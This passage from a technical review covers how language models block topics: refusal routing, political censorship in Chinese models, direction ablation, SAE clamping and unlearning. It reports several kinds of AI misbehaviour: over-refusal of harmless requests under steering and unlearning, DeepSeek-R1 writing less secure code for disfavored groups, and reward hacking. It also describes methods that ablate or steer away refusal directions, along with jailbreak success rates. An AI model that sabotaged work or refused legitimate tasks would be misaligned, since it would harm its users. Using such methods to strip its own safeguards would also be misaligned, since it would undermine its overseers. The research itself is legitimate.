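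If routing is a separate process, some part of the network should carry it out. In *How Alignment Routes*, Frank (2026) searched for that part among the attention heads of three models, using 120 pairs of sensitive and matched prompts in each. In Qwen3-8B, the sensitivity signal forms just before layer 17. One head at that layer attended to the sensitive word, but in the matched prompts it attended to punctuation. When Frank switched this head off, five of the six later heads he tested contributed less to a refusal.

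However, this head has only a small effect on its own. Exchanging its output between a sensitive prompt and its control changed the measured difference between the two by only about 1%. In Phi-4-mini, human raters classed all 33 answers to harmful requests as refusals before any intervention. Intervening on the corresponding head reduced the number of refusals to 32, while intervening on ten heads in several layers reduced it to 8. Routing therefore seems to be spread across many components, which makes it harder to change without affecting other things.

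One researcher, Frank, did all this work. He is now chief scientist at MACE AI, and he paid for the follow-up himself before he joined. He also found that small samples can mislead. When he first tested 46 models on 8 prompts each, Kimi-K2, a Chinese model, censored China-related questions 88 percentage points more often than matched Western ones. With 32 prompts the gap shrank to 9 points, and most of the other large differences also shrank or disappeared.

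### Slanted answers in place of refusals

By training a model to give approved answers, a developer can keep a topic blocked even as the refusal rate falls to zero. Frank reports this kind of change in Alibaba's Qwen models. An AI judge scored each Chinese-language answer for slant, from 1 (neutral) to 5 (pure government talking points).

| Model | Release | Refusals | Average slant of the other answers |
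|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | September 2024 | 1 of 16 | 4.33 |
| Qwen3-8B | April 2025 | 4 of 16 | 4.83 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | February 2026 | 0 of 16 | 5.00 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | February 2026 | 0 of 16 | 5.00 |

The same models scored about 1 on matched questions about Western events, such as Kent State, so the slant depends on the topic.

The move away from refusal rests on only four answers, and the refusal rate rose before it fell. The judge also flagged two of Qwen3.5-9B's answers as close to refusals because they were short stock statements. The slant was already high in 2024, so the later increase is a small further rise rather than a new method of control. The judge's labels are also of doubtful reliability, since on a related task it labelled 43 of 96 answers as evasive and a human rater agreed on only 14 of them. Frank calls the trend suggestive.

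Other studies find that models can block a topic without refusing to answer. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) reports a shift from refusing to reframing in models that read images as well as text. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* found that Chinese models tended to deflect rather than refuse when the request was in Chinese.

A model only has to represent a question about Tiananmen as forbidden to refuse it. To give the government's account instead, it has to represent which event the question is about and recall what the government says about it. Training a model to give slanted answers therefore favors keeping its representation of the topic. The training might still weaken the model's representation of facts that the approved account leaves out, and a probe for the topic would not detect that.

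### What removing the sensitivity direction did

If a direction in the hidden states triggers the censorship, removing it should let the model answer. Frank computed a political direction as the average hidden state for sensitive prompts minus the average for their controls, and ablated it. For comparison, he ablated a safety direction, which he computed from harmful and harmless prompts. People coded the answers from GLM-4-9B, DeepSeek-R1-7B and Phi-4-mini, with 32 answers per condition across the three models:

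| Answer | No edit | Political direction ablated | Safety direction ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 46.9% | 53.1% | 43.8% |
| Partly factual | 15.6% | 21.9% | 34.4% |
| Evasive | 18.8% | 12.5% | 15.6% |
| Confabulated | 15.6% | 12.5% | 6.2% |

Frank's figures support a much weaker claim than his statement that these models simply answer the question when he removes the censorship direction. Accurate answers rose from 15 (46.9%) to 17 (53.1%), which could easily be chance. If partly factual answers count too, the total rose from 20 to 24 when he ablated the political direction and to 25 when he ablated the safety direction, so the gain is not specific to the political direction.

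There was also little censorship to remove. In a larger test with 48 prompts per model, GLM-4-9B refused five before any edit, Phi-4-mini three and DeepSeek-R1-7B two. Ablating the political direction removed all ten refusals. In Phi-4-mini, however, ablating an unrelated sentiment direction at one layer changed the number of refusals by four, more than the three that ablating the political direction could have removed.

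In the panel, ablation did little visible damage to these models. No answer in any of the three conditions described the wrong event.

### Pearl Harbor for Tiananmen

By contrast, Qwen3-8B stopped refusing after the ablation but described the wrong events. It described Pearl Harbor when asked about Tiananmen, and Waterloo when asked about the Hundred Flowers campaign, Mao's brief invitation to criticise the Party in the 1950s. The percentages below are based on 96 answers with the political direction ablated and 48 with the safety direction ablated.

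| Answer | Political direction ablated | Safety direction ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong event | 39% | 0% |
| Wrong date for the right event | 20% | 6% |
| Generic filler that loses the topic | 14% | 2% |
| Garbled | 19% | 15% |
| Refusal | 0% | 35% |
| Evasive | 1% | 23% |
| Partly factual | 0% | 13% |
| Accurate | 1% | 0% |

Frank writes that 72% of the answers contained a wrong event or a wrong date. In the table, those two categories add up to 59%. The total reaches 72% only if it includes generic filler, which is still damage but not a false claim about history.

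He attributes this to entanglement. In Qwen3-8B, he argues, the direction that marks a question as sensitive also encodes the facts that identify the event, such as its country and year, so ablating the direction removes those facts too. In the other three models, the direction encodes little besides sensitivity.

The strength of the ablation is a rival explanation, because every setting Frank used for Qwen3-8B reversed the reading along the political direction instead of just removing it. He used strengths of 2, 5, 8, 12 and 20, which multiply the reading by −1, −4, −7, −11 and −19. Suppose sensitive prompts have an average reading of 6 and their controls an average of 2. A strength of 1 would move a typical sensitive prompt to 0, already below the controls' average. A strength of 2 would move it to −6, and a strength of 8 to −42.

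The direction points from the controls towards the sensitive prompts, so a strong ablation pushes the hidden state the opposite way, past the controls. If the controls include events outside China, the edit makes a question about Tiananmen look less and less like a question about China. Such a push might produce an answer about Pearl Harbor or Waterloo. In that case, these wrong answers would come partly from steering the model towards other topics, and milder edits might not cause them.

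Ablating the safety direction partly separates the two explanations. It garbled 15% of answers, nearly as many as the 19% for the political direction, so the strength of the edit probably causes much of the garbling. But it produced no wrong events, which suggests that those depend on what the political direction contains. Even at equal strength, however, ablating the political direction probably makes a larger change. The size of the change is α times the reading, and political questions probably have larger readings along the political direction than along the safety direction.

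Frank's precautions don't rule out either explanation. Before ablating the political direction, he removed its overlap with mathematics, coding, reasoning, writing and safety, but not with history or geography, the kinds of knowledge Qwen3-8B got wrong. As controls, he also ablated a random direction and directions for sentiment and formality, but he checked whether these ablations changed refusal, not whether they produced false facts.

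A later experiment suggests that confabulation isn't inevitable in this model. In *How Alignment Routes*, Frank subtracted increasing amounts of the political direction from Qwen3-8B's hidden states, and refusals of Tiananmen questions fell steadily from 100% to 0%. The AI judges' labels suggest that evasive or factual answers can replace the refusals. Frank treats these finer labels as exploratory, since only the count of refusals has been checked against human raters. If the labels are right, a milder edit could stop the model from refusing without making it describe a different event.

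The contrast with the other three models also may not be due to how the models organise knowledge. Qwen3-8B's answers come from a sweep of strengths, while the other models' answers come from a separate panel. A fair comparison would use the same prompts in all four models, include strengths of 1 and below, and count false facts at each strength. It would also include random edits that change the hidden states by the same amount. Until someone runs this comparison, entanglement in Qwen3-8B is plausible, but the 39% and 20% figures are not estimates of its size.

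The result also depends on the prompts used to compute the direction. With a direction computed from Tiananmen questions, Frank lowered Qwen3-8B's refusal rate on that topic from about 100% to 0%. With a direction computed from eight topics together, the refusal rate across those topics fell only from 23.6% to about 18.4%. The narrow direction probably works better because it contains more of what is specific to Tiananmen, but for the same reason it may remove more facts about the event. Qwen3-8B also refuses mostly on Tiananmen. In the follow-up, it refused all eight Tiananmen prompts but only one of the other 112.

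### Keeping the edit within the normal range

Cyberey and Evans (2025), in *Steering the CensorShip*, use an edit that avoids extreme values. They score how strongly a model refuses each prompt from the first few tokens of its possible answers, on a scale from −1 for full compliance to 1 for full refusal. They then compute a refusal–compliance direction, in which prompts with stronger scores count for more. Prompts with unclear scores provide a neutral point, h₀. With v as the direction, scaled to length one, the edit is

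h′ = h − [(h − h₀)·v]v + λkv.

The middle term moves the hidden state to the neutral point. The last term then moves it along the direction by λ times k, where k is roughly the largest reading the model produces on its own when it fully refuses. Since λ stays between −1 and 1, the edited reading is never further from neutral than k. If k is 6 and the neutral point is 0, λ = −1 sets every reading to −6. Frank's weakest setting, α = 2, also moves a reading of 6 to −6, and all his other settings move it below −6.

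They tested the edit on eight open models with 1.8 to 8 billion parameters. At λ = −1, the average probability that Qwen2.5-7B refused a harmful request fell from 0.91 to 0.06. At λ = 1, the probability that it refused a harmless one rose from 0.01 to 1.00. At λ = 0, which removes the signal without pushing either way, the probability of refusal averaged around 0.5, which may be why researchers who want an answer push past removal. The tests show that controlling refusal doesn't require extreme values of λ. However, they used prompts about harm rather than Chinese politics and scored refusal and harmfulness but not factual accuracy, so they leave open whether the models' answers stay accurate after the edit.

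### Suppressed reasoning in DeepSeek models

DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, so a block can affect the reasoning as well as the answer. DeepSeek also released smaller distilled models, which it made by training existing models on R1's answers. In these models, Cyberey and Evans found what they call thought suppression, where the model skips its reasoning on a sensitive topic and does not discuss the topic. They also extracted a direction for this behaviour. Steering the model in the opposite direction restored the reasoning and removed the censorship, which suggests that the model still had the relevant knowledge.

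*Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work by Naseh and colleagues, who found that R1's censorship persists across languages and transfers to models distilled from it. Because distillation trains a model only on text, a model can acquire a block from another model's outputs without being trained on that model's internal representations.

The full R1 model sometimes reasons at length before refusing. For *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the security company CrowdStrike ran the downloaded 671-billion-parameter model without DeepSeek's app or filters and asked it to write code for various organisations. When the organisation was Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, the model refused 45% of the time. In those cases, its reasoning contained a detailed plan for the task, often with pieces of code, but its final answer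 was a one-line apology. The reasoning sometimes also included remarks that the group was sensitive and that helping might be against policy, before returning to the technical work.

This is unusually direct evidence that a refusal can leave knowledge intact, because the model wrote much of the answer before it declined. The evidence also doesn't depend on a probe, which may detect information the model doesn't use. However, the example concerns coding skill rather than facts about Falun Gong.

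### Sensitive words and flawed code

CrowdStrike's main finding is that politically sensitive words made R1's code less secure even when R1 did not refuse the request. If that is right, training a model to block topics may harm an unrelated skill whenever one of those topics comes up.

The company wrote 50 coding tasks and combined each with 121 descriptions of who the code was for, such as a financial institution in Tibet or an organisation run by Uyghurs. The descriptions were irrelevant to the tasks. The company sent every combination to each model five times, for a total of 30,250 prompts per model. An AI judge rated the security of each answer. On 85 answers that a person also rated, the judge identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy.

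When the prompt did not describe where the code would be used, 19% of R1's answers contained vulnerable code. Lawfare, a publication on law and security, reports 16% for a Western open model in the same test. When the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, R1's rate rose to 27.2%. CrowdStrike describes this as an increase of almost 50%, which is relative to the 19% baseline. The absolute increase is about 8 percentage points, or roughly 20 more answers with vulnerable code out of 250.

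That example may be partly luck. If the baseline also rests on 250 answers and all the answers are independent, the 95% interval for the rise runs from about 1 to 16 points. With 121 descriptions, about six would have intervals that exclude zero by chance. However, the descriptions that CrowdStrike singles out share a theme, which chance alone would not produce. Falun Gong, Uyghurs and Tibet were all linked to less secure code. The finding would be more convincing with a correction for the number of comparisons and a replication by researchers with no commercial interest in the result.

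CrowdStrike suggests that training the model to favour the Party's views may have taught it to associate certain names with bad qualities, and that this association then affected the code it wrote. It does not think that DeepSeek trained the model to write bad code. It compares the effect to emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour leads to bad behaviour elsewhere.

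The effect may have little to do with Chinese politics. The OECD's *DeepSeek AI Generates Flawed Code for Disfavored Groups* (2025), an entry in its AI incident monitor, reports that the same research also found more flawed code for the Islamic State. Most models' training data presents that group as dangerous, so R1 may write worse code for any client it associates with danger or wrongdoing. News coverage of Tibet and the Uyghurs also contains a lot about conflict and repression, which could create a similar association without political training. Running the same prompts on a version of R1 from before its political training would help separate these explanations, because an association from news coverage should already be there.

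## What happens to other abilities when refusal is forced on

Researchers can switch steering off, which CrowdStrike could not do with DeepSeek-R1's political training. So they can steer a model to refuse more often, test it on general knowledge and arithmetic, and compare its scores with those of the same model without steering.

### How clamping works

Clamping is a form of steering that holds one SAE feature at a fixed strength. At a chosen layer, it works like this for every token:

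1. The SAE encodes the hidden state as a long list of feature strengths, nearly all of them zero.
2. The researcher replaces one feature's strength with a chosen value, such as 12 for a refusal feature.
3. The SAE decodes the edited list back into a hidden state.
4. The researcher adds back the reconstruction error, which is whatever the SAE failed to reproduce from the original hidden state.
5. The next layer receives the result, and the model continues as usual.

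Suppose the hidden state is (3, 4) and the SAE reproduces it as (2.9, 4.2), so the error is (0.1, −0.2). The refusal feature has the direction (0, 1) and is inactive. Clamping it to 12 changes the reproduction to (2.9, 16.2), and adding back the error gives (3, 16). The clamp has added 12 units of the refusal direction and changed nothing else. In general,

h′ = h + (c − z)d,

where c is the clamp value, z is the feature's strength before the edit and d is its direction. If the feature already had a strength of 5, the same clamp would add only 7 units. Most features are inactive on most tokens, though, so most tokens get the full push.

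### Refusal against accuracy in Phi-3 Mini

In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) tested clamping on Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model that had already had extensive safety training. Their sparse autoencoder had 24,576 features and used 32 per token. To find a refusal feature, they asked the model for a manual on making a Molotov cocktail and listed the 52 features that were active on at least two tokens of its refusal. They then clamped each of these to 12 on a sample of 250 prompts. Clamping feature 22373 increased refusals of unsafe prompts the most.

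The table compares this clamp with a system prompt that told the model, before the conversation began, to be responsible and not to generate harmful content. Wild Guard contains safe and unsafe requests, many of them disguised as fiction or hypothetical exercises. The safe prompts in XSTest contain alarming words, as in "How can I kill a Python process?" TruthfulQA tests whether the model repeats common misconceptions, and GSM8K contains school mathematics problems that the model solves in writing.

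| | No edit | Clamp at 10 | Clamp at 12 | System prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe prompts refused (Wild Guard) | 58.3% | 90.7% | 96.0% | 69.5% |
| Safe prompts refused (Wild Guard) | 6.0% | 40.6% | 68.4% | 18.1% |
| Safe prompts refused (XSTest) | 21.6% | 36.4% | 45.6% | 55.2% |
| MMLU accuracy | 68.8% | 58.6% | 36.0% | 68.0% |
| TruthfulQA accuracy | 65.0% | 60.1% | 53.8% | 67.2% |
| GSM8K accuracy | 82.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% | 83.5% |

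Raising the clamp from 10 to 12 increased refusals of unsafe prompts by only 5 points, but it lowered the MMLU score by 23 points and the GSM8K score by 34. MMLU questions have four options, so guessing would score 25%. At 12, the model had lost about three quarters of its advantage over guessing.

O'Brien and colleagues checked the benchmark answers for refusals and found none, so these losses came from wrong answers rather than over-refusal. Scores fell in every broad subject group of MMLU, including subjects unrelated to harm, such as mathematics. The steered model also chose option C far more often than the other three, although the correct answers are spread almost evenly among the four.

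The system prompt left accuracy almost unchanged but caused more over-refusal on XSTest than either clamp. A method can therefore cause over-refusal with little loss of accuracy. The system prompt also blocked far fewer unsafe Wild Guard requests than the clamps, so the methods were not compared at equal strictness.

In conversations where an attacker works towards a harmful request over several turns, the system prompt seemed to do about as well as the stronger clamp. Attacks succeeded 29% of the time with the prompt and 33% with the clamp at 12, compared with 56% for the unedited model. But O'Brien and colleagues also report a run with the system prompt in which 71% succeeded. They take the gap as a sign of how hard it is to use a language model as the judge, so these figures don't show which method works better.

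Weak clamps do much less damage to other abilities. O'Brien and colleagues clamped two refusal features to 4 and tested the model against an attack that appends an optimised string of characters to a harmful request. The attack's success rate fell from 54% to 13%, while the model's MMLU score fell by only 3 points and its GSM8K score rose by 2. But against an attack in which another language model keeps rewriting the request, clamping feature 22373 to 4 lowered the success rate only from 91% to 87%. Clamping it to 12 lowered the rate to 10% but caused all the damage shown in the table. A developer who wants a block to withstand determined users may therefore need a clamp strong enough to damage the model's other abilities.

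### The repeat on Llama 3.1 8B

O'Brien and colleagues used the same procedure on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and found two refusal features. These are the results for feature 28305, with refusal rates from Wild Guard:

| Clamp | Unsafe refused | Safe refused | MMLU | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.8% | 3.1% | 68.0% | 68.7% | 78.9% |
| 1.5 | 72.8% | 6.9% | 65.6% | 69.0% | 81.4% |
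| 2.0 | 76.5% | 8.5% | 63.4% | 67.3% | 76.6% |
| 2.5 | 80.0% | 11.9% | 59.1% | 64.6% | 60.7% |
| 3.0 | 82.2% | 16.2% | 53.1% | 60.3% | 7.1% |
| 4.0 | 84.5% | 25.0% | 40.0% | 53.5% | 0.4% |

The clamp values are not comparable with Phi-3 Mini's because the two models have different SAEs. The pattern is similar, but mathematical ability falls even more abruptly. Raising the clamp value from 2.5 to 3.0 cuts GSM8K accuracy from 61% to 7%, while refusals of unsafe prompts rise by 2 points.

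The paper's main summary of the Llama results lists over-refusal on XSTest as 60.65% at a clamp of 2.5. This is probably a copying error, because the full results list 8.00%, and 60.65% is the GSM8K score for the same setting. On Wild Guard, over-refusal was much milder in Llama than in Phi-3 Mini.

### Sorting out the causes

Reconstruction error does not explain why Phi-3 Mini lost other abilities under steering. In one control, O'Brien and colleagues replaced the hidden states with the sparse autoencoder's reconstructions, without steering. MMLU fell from 68.8% to 66.5%, while TruthfulQA and GSM8K rose slightly. Reconstruction error should have hurt the steered runs even less, because those runs added the error back, which cancels it exactly.

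Holding the feature on for every token is a more likely cause. A refusal feature is normally active on only some tokens, but the clamp also forces it on while the model reads a question about anatomy or writes the digits of a sum. The Llama results fit this explanation. The model's performance collapsed on GSM8K, which requires a chain of steps where one wrong number can spoil the rest, rather than the single letter that MMLU requires.

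O'Brien and colleagues also tried multiplying the feature's signal in Phi-3 Mini instead of fixing its value, which should have little effect on tokens where the signal is close to zero. A factor of 100 slightly raised refusals of safe prompts and did not lower accuracy. Factors above 500 sharply lowered MMLU accuracy. They conclude that the feature is weakly present in ordinary benchmark text. That may be right, but a factor of 500 can also amplify slight noise into a strong signal. Clamping the feature only on the first few tokens of the answer, where a refusal usually begins, would be a more direct test.

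The clamp may also push hidden states outside the narrow range that later layers normally receive. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) measured the lengths of Llama 3.1 8B's hidden states on 5,918 question-answer pairs. After the first three layers, the standard deviation of the length was only 1.7% to 8% of the average, depending on the layer. Adding a vector half as long as the hidden state and at right angles to it would increase the length by about 12% (√1.25 ≈ 1.12), or 1.5 to 7 standard deviations.

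The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes tests in which SAE-based erasure left 44.7% to 100% of hidden states with lengths outside the normal range, depending on the SAE. Those edits lowered features, so the figures don't apply directly to a clamp that raises a refusal feature.

Steering can damage a model's other abilities even when it keeps the length of the hidden states constant. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) compared two steering methods that preserve this length. At high strengths, one made the model much worse at predicting text and lowered its MMLU score, while the other often did much less harm. The two methods turn individual tokens' hidden states by different angles, so a state can have a normal length and still point in an abnormal direction.

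*Why Steering Works* (2026) proposes a general version of this idea. In its account, training confines hidden states to a curved region, steering moves them in a straight line, and the model's abilities decline as the states leave the region. The paper assumes this decline rather than deriving it, so the account describes the shape of O'Brien and colleagues' results better than it explains them.

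### Predicting which features will cause side effects

The remaining possible explanation is entanglement. O'Brien and colleagues found some evidence of it with another kind of steering, which makes chosen attention heads in Phi-3 Mini attend more to the system prompt. When they picked 64 heads for their effect on toxic requests, refusals of unsafe Wild Guard prompts rose from 69.5% to 91.6%, but MMLU accuracy fell to 56.3%. When they first restricted the choice to heads that hardly affected a multiple-choice task, accuracy stayed about the same, but refusals rose only to 70.8%. They could not find heads that changed refusals without also changing accuracy.

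Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, tested whether anyone could tell in advance which features will disturb others. He chose 300 SAE features in each of four models, from the tiny Pythia-70M to Llama 3.1 8B. For each feature, he added one unit of its direction to the last token's hidden state in a range of texts. He then measured two things:

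- **Stability**: whether steering changed the model's next-token scores in the same way from one text to another.
- **Collateral**: how many features in a later layer moved by more than a small threshold, relative to the size of the effect on the output.

He tried to predict these from statistics that require no steering, such as how close a feature's direction is to others, how often the feature is active alongside them, and how strongly it directly affects next-token scores. A simple regression did this moderately well. On features not used to fit it, its predicted ranking by number of disturbed features correlated with the measured ranking at 0.63 in Llama, 0.61 in Pythia, 0.56 in GPT-2 and 0.38 in Gemma-2-2B.

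Selecting features by these predictions helped less consistently. In Llama, steering with the 25 features with the cleanest predictions caused 26% less collateral damage than steering with the 25 with the messiest, although both groups changed the output by about the same amount. The cleanest group was no more stable. Selection improved both measures in GPT-2 but only stability in Pythia. In Gemma, it reduced collateral damage by 4% and did not improve stability.

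In GPT-2, the best single predictor was how closely neighbouring features crowd a feature's direction, as the interference account would suggest. In Llama, it was the feature's direct effect on next-token scores. When Duan used a dictionary four times as large for Llama, the predictions still worked, but selecting features became less reliable. He measured disturbance in other features, not benchmark accuracy, and he steered one token instead of keeping a feature on throughout. His results show that some features cause more disturbance than others in ordinary use, but not whether choosing a less disruptive one would have preserved Phi-3 Mini's arithmetic.

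### Gentler ways to steer

If the force of an edit causes the damage, gentler edits should cause less. *Angular Steering* (2025) rotates a hidden state within a plane instead of adding a vector to it, so its length doesn't change. For example, a quarter turn moves (3, 0) to (0, 3), whereas adding (0, 3) would give (3, 3), which is 41% longer. In tests at every 10 degrees around the circle, models largely kept their benchmark scores. Smaller models lost accuracy on every benchmark at some angles, which the paper attributes to interference from another feature in the same plane.

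Another approach changes a hidden state only when it passes a limit. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) uses such a cap to stop a model from gaming its tests instead of solving the task. The paper argues that capping makes smaller changes than adding a vector everywhere, but its comparison of how far each method moves the hidden states used only five samples. A cap can suppress an unwanted behaviour, whereas forcing refusal on requires strengthening a behaviour.

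Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, designed a push that should vanish on harmless prompts. Ordinary refusal steering adds the same vector r to a question about who created Superman as to one about bombs. AlphaSteer computes the push from the hidden state itself:

h′ = h + λΔh,

where λ is the strength and Δ is a matrix that the method learns in two steps. It first finds directions that harmless prompts hardly use and restricts Δ to those, so that Δh is close to zero for such prompts. It then fits Δ so that Δh is close to r for malicious prompts.

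Suppose harmless prompts have hidden states such as (3, 0) and (5, 0), and a malicious one has (4, 2). Only the second number distinguishes them, so Δ can multiply the first by 0 and the second by r/2. This adds nothing to the harmless states and adds r to the malicious one.

Sheng and colleagues report that AlphaSteer resisted jailbreaks better than earlier steering methods and largely preserved general abilities. But the guarantee covers only prompts similar to the harmless ones used to compute the matrix. If a harmless question about the history of explosives had the hidden state (4, 1), it would get half the push. A topic block would often have this problem, because the harmless questions most important to protect are those closest to the topic. AlphaSteer also depends on a linear difference between harmful and harmless prompts, so it contains a detector, as do systems that steer only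 after a separate check.

A selective edit can lose its benefit if researchers misjudge where ordinary text lies. The steering method that lowered a model's MMLU score by 16 points in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* was meant to act only on tokens on the wrong side of a boundary. It largely preserved the model's abilities when used for compassion. When used for honesty, it also steered neutral tokens in Llama 3.3 70B, because they fell on the wrong side too.

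At moderate strengths, even plain vector steering can do fairly little harm to other abilities. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) reports that accuracy on MMLU and a trivia benchmark typically changed by less than 5 points, though it also reports changes of 8.5 and 12.3 points. In *Shifting Perspectives*, Siddique, Khalid and colleagues tuned eight vectors to reduce social biases and found that these affected MMLU scores less than prompting, fine-tuning or one other method did. Neither result concerns forced refusal, which may need stronger steering.

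Parts of a refusal vector may also be unnecessary for steering refusal. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) found that different methods of steering refusal share a small set of dimensions that produce most of the effect. Randomly deleting up to about 40% of a vector's numbers left most of that effect in place. A smaller edit might do less damage to other abilities, but that would need to be tested separately.

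### Side effects that benchmarks miss

Claims that a method preserves a model's abilities usually rest on a few benchmarks, which can miss some effects, as Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) showed. The company steered Claude 3 Sonnet with 29 features related to social bias and politics, at strengths from −20 to 20. MMLU accuracy stayed close to normal at strengths between −5 and 5 and fell sharply outside that range.

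Within the safe range, steering still had effects that the features' labels did not predict. A feature for awareness of gender bias raised the model's gender bias score by 10% and its age bias score by 13%. Turning up a feature for opposition to abortion increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while a feature for immigration increased them by only 3.9%. Anthropic found these effects because it happened to test for age bias and views on immigration.

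*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that finds side effects without researchers having to specify in advance what to look for. It gives the original and altered models the same prompts, grouped by subject. For each group, a language model reads about 20 pairs of answers and proposes a difference between the two models. Another language model then uses that description to guess which model wrote each of a set of new answers. The system keeps the description only if the guesses are significantly more accurate than chance, after correcting for the number of descriptions tested.

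Pope and colleagues tested the system by secretly giving one copy of a model a personality through its prompt. They tried 36 personalities, and the system identified the right one in every run.

They then altered ten facts in a Llama 3 8B model by rewriting specific weights. A conventional test that scores yes-or-no answers on personality and values showed almost no change. Using free-form answers to prompts on the same subjects, the system confirmed differences in an average of 41 of 135 groups, and it confirmed 37 of 50 for prompts about people and groups. The edited model kept bringing up Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union, and described entertainers as political figures. One of the ten edits concerned Tirana, the capital of Albania.

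The system's results depend on which prompts the auditor supplies. For a model trained to forget Harry Potter, it found no differences on the personality prompts but ten on the prompts about people. Pope and colleagues did not test it on steering. An obvious next step would be to run it on a model clamped at mild strengths, where benchmark scores look normal.

### Is the damage due to the feature or the force?

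Phi-3 Mini also lost accuracy when O'Brien and colleagues clamped a feature for Western philosophy. The drop could be even larger than with the refusal feature, so the loss of skills was not specific to refusal. The model brought up philosophy in answers to unrelated questions and invented facts, such as that the computer scientist Alan Turing created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles.

The same kind of damage appears in other models. In a small test on Gemma-3-12B, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) steered three features associated with reasoning. Accuracy on difficult science questions fell from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% or 33.3%, depending on the feature. Steering can apparently disrupt a model even with a random feature, although making it refuse requires the right one. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026)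 found that steering with a random feature reduced refusals of safe and unsafe prompts to almost zero, which it takes as a sign of general disruption.

All 29 of Anthropic's features also had roughly the same safe range, which is easier to explain by the size of the push than by what each feature represents. But the test was coarse. If its nine strengths were evenly spaced, they were 5 apart, so a feature that failed at 6 would have looked the same as one that failed at 9.

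Force cannot be the whole explanation, because equally effective pushes can have very different costs. O'Brien and colleagues' second refusal feature for Llama allows a close comparison. At a clamp of 2.5, it produced the same refusal rate on unsafe prompts as feature 28305 did at 2.0:

| | Feature 28305 at 2.0 | Feature 22992 at 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe prompts refused (Wild Guard) | 76.5% | 76.5% |
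| Safe prompts refused (Wild Guard) | 8.5% | 7.9% |
| MMLU | 63.4% | 62.0% |
| TruthfulQA | 67.3% | 52.8% |
| GSM8K | 76.6% | 38.9% |

With feature 22992, the model solved about half as many mathematics problems for the same amount of refusal. The clamp was slightly stronger, which may account for some of the gap, since GSM8K scores fall steeply in this range. But the model still scored 60.7% with feature 28305 clamped at 2.5, so the feature's direction matters too. Overlap with other features probably affects how strong the clamp can be before skills fail, and which skills fail first.

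On this evidence, the damage comes mainly from the crudeness of the intervention, and the degree of entanglement makes it better or worse. The evidence lacks a control in which the model is steered with a random vector of the same length and scored on the same benchmarks. Entanglement would explain little of the damage if the random vector did as much harm as the refusal feature, but more than these results suggest if it did much less.

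None of these experiments measures how entangled a blocked topic is with other knowledge. A refusal feature represents a way of responding, so the drop in MMLU score doesn't show whether a model's representation of Tiananmen overlaps with its representation of Chinese history. The philosophy feature does represent a subject, but clamping it made the model talk about philosophy rather than avoid it. To measure how blocking a subject affects other knowledge, researchers have to remove that subject and then test the model on the most closely related ones.

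## Removing a topic from the weights or from the training data

Refusal training and steering leave much of the information about a topic in a model's weights, where a jailbreak or further training may recover it. Developers can try to prevent this by removing the information through unlearning, which retrains a finished model, or by leaving the material out of the training data.

Most research on both routes concerns dangerous biology and hacking rather than politics. The usual test is WMDP, a set of four-option questions about knowledge related to biological and cyber weapons, where guessing scores 25%. Removal looks successful if the WMDP score falls towards 25% and the MMLU score does not change. Because unlearning may suppress the answers without removing the knowledge, researchers also train the altered model on more text and measure how fast the WMDP score recovers. A model that has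 lost the facts should need about as much text to learn them as one that never had them.

### Pushing the topic's hidden states aside

Representation misdirection is a common unlearning method, and its best-known version is RMU. It trains on two collections of text. For text on the unwanted topic, it pushes the hidden states at one layer towards a chosen vector. For all other text, it tries to keep them where they were. In the version that Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond forgetting*, used for most of their tests, training minimises the average of

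a‖h′ − (h + cv)‖² + b‖g′ − g‖²,

where h is the original hidden state for a text on the topic, g is the original for any other text, and h′ and g′ are the same states in the model during training. The vector v has length one, c sets how far the push goes, and a and b weight the two goals.

Steering would make the same change from outside while the model runs. This training adjusts the weights so that the model makes the change itself, ideally only on the unwanted topic. To do that, the model must still distinguish the topic from everything else, so successful training leaves it with some way of recognising what it was supposed to forget.

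The vector is usually random. Dang and colleagues suggest that a large random component adds so much noise to the hidden states that later layers can't retrieve the facts. The vector has to stay the same throughout training. When they drew a new one at every step, the effects cancelled out, and the WMDP score of Zephyr-7B, an open chat model, fell only from 54.4% to 53.1%. With a fixed vector, it fell to 26.5%.

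They then replaced the random vector with one that carries meaning. For refusal, they trained a probe to separate harmful instructions from harmless ones and used the probe's direction as v. The unlearning still worked, but the models also started refusing harmless instructions:

| Model | Vector | Harmless instructions refused | WMDP | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | No unlearning | 8.6% | 54.4% | 58.4% |
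| Zephyr-7B | Random | 9.6% | 26.0% | 54.9% |
| Zephyr-7B | Refusal | 37.5% | 26.7% | 51.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | No unlearning | 3.8% | 58.7% | 63.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | Random | 4.8% | 34.0% | 62.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | Refusal | 100.0% | 31.8% | 62.5% |

Llama refused every harmless instruction, yet its MMLU score fell by only 1.3 points, so a developer who checked only WMDP and MMLU would have called this a success. The harmless instructions came from a general collection, so the push had spread far beyond biology and hacking. One reason may be that the "other text" on which training held the hidden states in place was all Wikipedia articles, which don't look much like instructions to a chatbot.

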